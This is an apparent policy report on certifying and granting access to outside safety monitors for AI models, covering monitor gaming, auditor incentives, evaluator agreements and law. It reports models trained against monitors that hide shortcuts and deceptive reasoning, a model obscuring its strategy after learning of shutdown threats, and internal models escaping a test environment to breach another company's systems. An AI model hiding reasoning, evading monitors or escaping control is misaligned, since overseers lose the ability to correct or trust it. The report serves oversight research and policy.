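| Send activations to the maker | The maker's honesty and security | The developer to send everything | Very heavy data traffic | A breach exposes prompts and details of the model |
| Run the probe on the developer's ordinary servers | The maker's code, unless the maker sends only weights | The developer to run the probe unchanged and keep it secret | A few per cent of speed | The developer controls the check on itself |
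| Run the model and probe in isolated hardware | The chip makers and the agreed program | The same, and the developer to send all traffic there | About 1–8% of speed if well configured, plus the probe | Physical attacks, and a secret probe is hard to inspect |
| Return only scores or flags | The maker's choice of what to measure | The developer to report results honestly | Very little | Exact scores can reveal the probe or users' traits |
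| Vet makers and limit requests | Whoever does the vetting | The vetting to be fair | Delay and paperwork | Attackers can hack a genuine supplier |

A developer could combine several of these by vetting the maker, accepting only a file of weights, running the probe in isolated hardware and sending out only flags. The maker's secret would then be fairly safe, but the developer couldn't examine the probe it was running on its users. Someone with access to the probe and no stake in either company would have to examine it instead.

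## Whether certification and independence withstand gaming

An examiner with no stake in the developer or the monitor's maker could certify that a monitor met a stated standard in a stated configuration. This would give customers the evidence of quality that today's catalogues lack. But several parties gain if a monitor looks better than it is. Its maker wants it to pass and may tune it to the test. A developer may prefer a lenient monitor that rarely interrupts its service. And if the developer uses a monitor's verdicts in training, the model can change in ways that make the monitor miss more problems.

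Attackers also learn from a monitor's verdicts which requests get through, though limits on repeated attempts can slow them down.

### Monitors tuned to the test

Makers of safety classifiers usually collect public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, train on one part and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this method overstates a classifier's performance. Fomin, who works at the monitor maker Zenity, trained linear probes on four open-weight models using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts.

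In the usual kind of test, the probe for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a 0.996 probability of rating a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on the one left out. The probability fell to 0.912, so the probe put 88 pairs in a thousand in the wrong order instead of four. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

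Many of the datasets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from. One harmless dataset consists of Enron emails. A probe that learns to treat anything formatted like those emails as safe will classify them all correctly, but it may miss a malicious instruction in a similar email. The probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of the Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and on 17.4% when it included none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this kind of problem, and none came close to eliminating the gap.

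Test data that resembles training data also makes it hard to tell good products from crude ones. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a classifier based only on which words a prompt contained was competitive with large guardrail models on prompts similar to its training data.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the public prompts right, the best score, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Two models with mediocre public scores did best on the new prompts, with about 50% each, so a buyer who relied on the public ranking would have chosen badly.

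Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of harmless ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which rarely flags anything, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, about as much as the change in the mix alone would cause. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of the harmful prompts in the whole test, so it would have scored about 83% on the new set if the new prompts had been no harder than the rest. Young cautions that the new prompts differed in style from the public ones and that the drop doesn't prove the model had trained on the test. A certifier can at least avoid the problem of the mix by reporting detection and false-alarm rates separately.

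A monitor can also fail a test because it was built for a different job. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unfamiliar prompts. The paper treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the detector is designed to catch prompt injection, and Fomin found that it also caught none of the ordinary harmful requests in that study. The zero may partly reflect a mismatch between the detector and the test, so a certificate should state which harms it covers.

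### Hidden test sets

A certifier can make tuning to its test harder by keeping the prompts secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, keeps its prompts secret and publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions that aren't in the real test.

Secrecy matters more now because public tests are leaking into training data faster. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an AI agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given, while its predecessor never did. The paper also found open-weight models that could reproduce complete test questions and answers. A monitor built from such a model could inherit the answers to a public safety test without its maker intending it. The paper proposes recalculating a benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong, which a certifier could also do when it suspects a leak.

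But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping a test secret doesn't help if its source material is already in the training data, or if new questions follow a pattern that the model knows well. A certifier that lightly rewrote published attacks would therefore learn little about how a monitor handles new ones. It would need prompts from sources that monitor makers haven't used, such as recent incidents or its own testers.

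Test prompts may also stop being secret after one use, because with hooks like Microsoft's and Anthropic's, a supplier could keep a copy of every prompt it receives. The certifier would have to write new prompts for each test, or run the monitor on its own computers with no connection to the supplier.

A monitor's maker can also beat a hidden test by trying repeatedly. Suppose a certifier uses 400 harmful prompts and requires a detection rate of 83%. A maker submits 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true detection rate of 80%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is roughly three in four. The certifier can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and using fresh prompts each time.

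### Who chooses and pays the checker

A secret test is of little use if the tester wants the monitor to pass. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system.

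| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

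Under the usual system, a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Many auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests they didn't always take them. They tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers sent engineers to check, they found that 29% of audits had reported a reading within the limit when the true reading was above it.

The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting more honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

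The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, for example, a factory can still pay them on the side for a good report. If engineers check the work but factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. The results come from one heavily industrial state with a regulator that punished serious violations, and may not carry over to AI.

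Much the same conflict of interest can arise when a developer chooses a monitor and when the monitor's maker chooses a tester. A public body could address the conflict in choosing testers by assigning qualified ones at random and paying them from a fund to which all makers contribute. TSA, by contrast, let scanner vendors choose and pay their own outside testers, then repeated the tests itself. Assigning monitors to developers at random would be harder, because a monitor has to suit the model and the service. A regulator could instead require developers to choose from monitors that had passed an independent test, and could limit how far developers could raise the alarm thresholds.

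Re-checks would also have to work differently. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same chimney again, typically about ten days later, but missed harmful requests are much harder to find. In the earlier example of 20 misses among 10 million daily requests, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen requests that the monitor had passed would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the misses. The reviewer would do better to send known harmful test requests through the live service, without warning, and count how many the monitor flagged. Any bonus for accuracy would also have to account for false alarms, or a maker could earn it by flagging nearly everything.

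### Models trained against a monitor

Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and may subtract a penalty when a monitor catches a violation. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates. Suppose each forbidden shortcut adds 10 points to an agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 30. Training discourages a shortcut that the monitor catches 80% of the time, because its expected value is 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −14 points. But it encourages a shortcut caught only 20% of the time, which has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +4 points.

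More training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. A better monitor leaves fewer shortcuts worth taking, but Baum argues that this only continues a cat-and-mouse game. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

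Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although the run was small and wasn't used for any model Google released.

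A perfect monitor that relied on what the model openly stated in its reasoning could have caught about 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run, but only 64% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their typical features, the number left unstated roughly quadrupled. The monitor would still have raised fewer alarms, so anyone who judged the run by how often it did so would have concluded that the model was improving.

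Light training pressure may do less harm. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that adding a monitor of chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, to the training reward could make agents both more capable and better behaved as long as the training didn't push too hard. OpenAI later graded some models' reasoning by accident during training and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well monitors could read it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety organisation Redwood Research, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

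Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an experiment with a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects and obscure its reasoning about them. A monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive conversations. Further training made the model more open about defects and its remaining deception easier to detect. But a developer would first have to know that the model's reasoning had become misleading, and might not learn this from the monitor's alarms.

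A certifier should therefore ask whether verdicts from the monitor, or from a similar one, influenced the model's training. It should also ask whether the developer trained several versions of the model and released the one with the fewest alarms, since this also selects for evasion, though more weakly. An outside monitor has an advantage if its maker can keep its verdicts out of training. This is easier with a reviewing monitor that reports to a third party than with a blocking monitor, because the developer can see every request that a blocking monitor stops. A contract could forbid the developer to train on records of the blocked requests, but the certifier would need access to training logs to check.

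### Publishing results without helping attackers

Customers need to compare monitors, but a detailed list of what each one misses would also help attackers. Young described the most successful attacks only in general terms, withheld the full templates, and, before publication, notified organisations that used the guardrails. Fomin published the test code but not the trained probes, and argued that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing where classifiers fail.

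A certifier could publish the exact configuration, the date, the broad types of harm covered, and the detection and false-alarm rates with their margins of error. It could tell the maker about the specific failures in private and set a deadline for fixing them. It could also keep test prompts secret until it retired them.

Publishing only "pass" or "fail" would be safer, but it would give makers little reason to exceed the pass mark and would hide how close each product came to failing. In Gujarat, lenient auditors reported a great many readings just below the limit, which attracted less attention from the regulator than readings above it.

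AI models may also learn from what certifiers publish, because developers train models on text from the internet. In the customer-service experiment, researchers first trained the model on documents that taught it to conceal defects. Further documents said that a monitor read the model's reasoning and that the company would shut the model down if the monitor caught it. The model began to make its strategy harder to read, although none of the documents gave an example of disguised reasoning and nobody penalised the model for what it wrote. The researchers wrote those documents to produce this effect, so an ordinary test report would probably do much less. Still, the result is a reason to omit detailed descriptions of how a monitor works from public reports, or at least to keep them out of training data.

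### Exact configurations and frequent updates

The safest certificate covers one version of a monitor attached to one version of a model, much as ECAC's listings name the scanner, the algorithm and even the trays. A certifier can't assume that a good result on one model will hold for another. One of Fomin's datasets contains malicious instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools. Among probes trained without that dataset, one on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while one on a small Qwen model caught none. The two models come from different companies, so an update to a single model would probably change the results less.

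Small changes to a monitor's instructions can also change how well it performs. Young tested five guardrail models with seven sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Fomin used an ordinary language model as a monitor, and its detection rate for hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93% depending on how its own prompt was worded. The prompt with the 93% detection rate also had a false-alarm rate of 18.9%.

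But testing every configuration takes time. If a developer releases a new model every 30 days and certification takes a week, the current model is uncertified for almost a quarter of the time. If certification takes a month or more, the developer will have replaced each model by the time its certificate arrives. The developer could delay each release until the monitor passes, but it would lose sales to competitors that didn't wait, and customers would wait longer for security fixes.

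The certifier can save time by matching each retest to the change that made it necessary.

| Change | Suitable retest |
|---|---|
| Same model and monitor on new hardware | Check that scores on a fixed set of inputs stay the same |
| New alarm threshold | Recalculate both error rates from stored scores |
| New time limit or error rule | Test the connection under heavy load and during an outage |
| New wording in the monitor's instructions | Repeat the full hidden test |
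| New model with the same text monitor | Compare the old and new models' sessions, with some fresh prompts |
| New model with an activation probe | Retrain the probe and repeat the full hidden test |
| Model trained against the monitor | Suspend the certificate and test for behaviour that the monitor now misses |

Several of these tests could run automatically within hours, but the last one can't, because someone has to find out what the model does when its reasoning and the monitor's alarms no longer reveal it. The certifier depends on the developer to report each change, so a developer could avoid a full test by calling a new model a minor update. Attestations from isolated hardware would make undisclosed changes easier to detect.

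### Certifying the maker's process

The alternative is to certify a maker's process instead of each product. The certifier would examine how the maker collects examples, keeps test data separate from training data, tests new versions, and withdraws a faulty one. A maker that passed could then update its monitors without asking permission each time. This would particularly suit activation probes, because makers have to retrain them often. It would also cost small firms less than a full outside test every month.

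Good procedures on paper don't guarantee good results. In Gujarat, each audit team had to meet technical standards and get a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet 29% of audits under the usual system contained false passes, because auditors with the required skills didn't have enough reason to use them honestly.

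Honest companies can also fail to follow their own procedures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each accidentally let training penalties or grades reach their models' written reasoning. Anthropic did so more than once, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for it. The article adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so the incidents may not be typical of its safety work. But they show that a certifier needs evidence from training runs as well as a description of the rules.

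Process certification is more credible when the certifier also tests some of the products. Suppose a maker releases 12 versions a year and the certifier gives each one a 20% chance of a full, unannounced test, the same rate as in Gujarat. The chance of at least one test is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%, so a maker that cut corners on every version would probably get caught within the year. A single bad version would still have an 80% chance of going untested. To deter this, the penalty for failing would have to be more than five times what the maker could gain by cutting corners once.

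This may be acceptable for a monitor that stops employees from pasting customer records into a prompt, because a month of poor performance does limited damage and the next test may reveal the problem. It's a poor reason to trust a monitor meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons, where one missed request could be disastrous and no later penalty would undo the harm. Before releasing a new model that relies on such a monitor, the developer should wait for a test of the exact configuration, even if the test takes a week.

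## Agreements and laws that give outsiders access

Certifiers and makers of outside monitors can work only if the developer gives them access, either by agreement or because a law requires it. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders much deeper access than before, but they gave it to evaluators, who study a model or a company's safety practices and then write a report. An evaluator may inspect a developer's monitors without connecting one of its own.

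### From testing models to working inside companies

Most outside evaluators used to test a nearly finished model through the developer's programming interface, often with little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Governments sometimes got more access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given researchers at US and UK government institutes access to models, classifiers and training data to test how well the models resisted attack.

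METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company monitored its own use of AI. The companies decided which of the non-public information METR could publish.

In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the monitors that watch the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. This is good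 evidence that outsiders can find faults in a developer's monitors that the developer has missed, although one person examined only part of the system.

An investigation at OpenAI in July and August was harder. OpenAI's internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

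Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Microsoft's and Anthropic's hooks wouldn't have caught it either, since they cover customers' agents, not models a developer is still testing. To help with such incidents, an interface for independent monitors would have to cover a developer's internal use of AI.

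After the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on secure workspaces, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), which quotes OpenAI's description of each project, and on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

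| Organisation | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internals | Its own analysis platform, inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed | Samples of saved models, records of the run and of its monitoring |
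| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |

Goodfire's project comes closest to an independent monitor that reads a closed model's activations. Analysing the model's internals almost certainly involves reading its activations, and OpenAI lists "training run monitoring" among the aims. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The project shows that OpenAI will let an outside company read activations on OpenAI's premises and for OpenAI's benefit, which is very different from letting a customer or a public body choose the monitor.

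OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use, so none of the four organisations is there to watch customers' live requests. METR may test monitors that run live. It recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another round.

Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI keeps some control over what the public learns. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the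 agreement.

Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read it.

OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a deadline, or a developer could hold up an embarrassing report by working slowly.

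OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs and provides the devices and office space, but Transluce takes no payment, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The other incentive remains because OpenAI still chooses its assessors, approves Transluce's individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

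### Whether this is "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes stronger criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

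OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The dispute had intensified by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to examine training, evaluations and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

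Evaluators checking monitors especially need access to staff. With the right records, they can measure how often a monitor misses known misbehaviour, but they may need an engineer to tell them that some servers run with no monitor at all. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. The terms and the evaluators' own accounts of them support that conclusion.

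### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues.

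Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's team can follow events over time instead of arriving for a week of tests. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and doesn't have a bank regulator's legal powers. Its job is to assess risks and publish its conclusions. Its staff may learn a great deal about what Anthropic's monitors catch and miss, but they don't operate a monitor that can raise an alarm or stop an agent.

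Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

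### The White House deadlines

Six companies have made a broader but vaguer promise. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
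|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The list assigns monitoring to the company's own team. Companies must hire the outside auditor by a deadline, but the audit itself has no required end date. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of honoring the accord.

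The commitments are voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon, which already let customers use outside monitors or guardrails, aren't among the six companies. The technical controls due in January could include an interface for outside monitors if the government or the auditors ask for one.

### Three proposals for deeper access

The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues is meant to give companies, evaluators and governments a common vocabulary for describing access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to a model and read its replies, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model, including all its activations, and retrain it.

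The taxonomy also has levels for how much evaluators learn about training and safeguards, and for how much time they get before release, from none to more than 20 working days. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while evaluating a model far more capable than its predecessors might require white-box access and comprehensive information.

An outside probe would need at least grey-box access. But the taxonomy is for evaluators who write their own prompts, whereas a monitor has to read other people's. A version for monitors would also have to specify whose requests the monitor can read, how soon it receives them and whether it can block anything.

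Charnock and colleagues admit that deeper access brings risks and extra work. Evaluators who examine safety classifiers learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another. Developers also need staff to supervise the work, and the people with the right experience may be busy. They suggest safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, logs of every action, confidentiality agreements and escorts on site. They consider privacy-preserving tools, including protected hardware, too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at large scale. The more recent speed tests on NVIDIA chips suggest that slowness is now a smaller obstacle for protected hardware.

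In the same month, a much larger group published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making. The group defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the group recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the group says the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

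Under the auditing plan, automated tools would supplement periodic reviews by continuously checking for changes in how a model's programming interface behaves or how the developer has configured the system. An audit finding would lapse automatically once the facts behind it changed. The tools would detect that a developer had replaced a model or moved a threshold, which a certifier of monitors needs to know. They wouldn't look for harm in users' requests, so they would complement an outside safety monitor but couldn't replace one.

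Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and that the supply of good auditors will grow too slowly. They propose rules against shopping for lenient auditors, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under review. Several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They would gain if its proposals were adopted, although the rules would also restrict their organisations.

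Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, which would give evaluators the most continuous access. They recommend that evaluators stay permanently, see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious problems that the developer didn't fix would go to its board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

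The paper recommends that every assessment cover three areas, one of which is the monitoring of a developer's own agents. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover all important activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly. This would test both the alarms and the response to them, whereas a second monitor on the same traffic checks only the alarms.

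An embedded evaluator who could see the serving software and its logs could confirm that the developer was running an outsider's probe unchanged on all the traffic, without either company having to send activations anywhere.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task, and that developers fear damage to their reputation or legal trouble. Assessments also take staff time and may delay other work. They suggest supervising visitors, separating them from unrelated projects, limiting what they take away and using standard contracts. These problems have known solutions, because nuclear plants, banks and food factories already accept inspectors on site, though the law usually requires those companies to do so.

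### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the strongest right of access. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether the developer complies with the act, if the developer's documents don't settle this, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

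The wording looks broad enough to include activations. But the Commission must state the purpose of each request and the reasons for it, and the purpose must be an evaluation. These conditions suit an investigation of one model better than a monitor that reads every user request for years.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, requires more of them in ordinary times. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions, and must give those evaluators "appropriate" access. After release, signatories must also let independent evaluators use the model for free, with its reasoning text where available. Evaluators can then keep testing the model with their own prompts, but they don't see what real users send. Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because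 the code leaves "appropriate" undefined.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The law doesn't require an outside assessment, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used very few outside evaluators.

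Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires third-party audits, which California's law does not. Charnock and colleagues list SB 315 among current regulatory requirements and quote its provision that large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework, so it would have grounds to ask whether outside monitors were running only if the developer's framework described using them.

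None of these provisions requires a developer to accept an outside monitor in live use. The Commission's power to demand technical access comes closest, but it is for a regulator conducting an evaluation. Under these rules, a developer that offers hooks does so voluntarily and can withdraw them or change what they cover.

### Who could set a standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. There are none for outside monitors either, and a large buyer, a regulator or an industry body could try to set them.

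A buyer can require access by contract, without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive work such as health and defence. The same contracts could require an interface for outside monitors and specify its exact data format, time limit and error rule. TSA's experience with airport scanners shows that this can be slow even for a dominant customer, and no government is a dominant customer in AI. A contract would also protect only the government's own use, unless the developer found it cheaper to offer the same interface to everyone.

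A regulator can bind unwilling developers and can act for people who are harmed by someone else's AI agent and have no contract with anyone involved. But lawmakers tend to leave technical detail to others. The EU code, for example, refers to "appropriate" access without defining it. A law that specified the detail could be out of date within a few model releases. Regulators are better placed to decide who must offer access, and to whom, than to define which activations a probe receives.

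An industry body can write detailed rules and revise them quickly. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations that includes "sufficient technical access" to the system under review. Transluce will use it to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The forum can't compel a developer to meet those conditions. AEF-1 is also about how evaluators work, so a standard for monitors would still need rules for a continuous connection. If developers dominated the body that wrote those rules, they could leave out whatever they preferred not to share.

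Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would be a nonprofit, so it could move faster than a government department, but the government would approve its standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A similar body could accredit makers of monitors and certify their products. It would have power only over auditors and monitor makers, so a developer could still refuse to let any of them connect.

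An industry body could probably do most of what is needed to standardize interfaces for monitors that read text and tool calls. Microsoft and Anthropic already offer hooks, and their customers and suppliers would gain from a common format. Access to activations is harder to secure because developers have good reasons to keep them private and customers have little leverage. An industry body could specify an interface for activations too, but a developer would probably adopt it only if a law or a very large contract required it.
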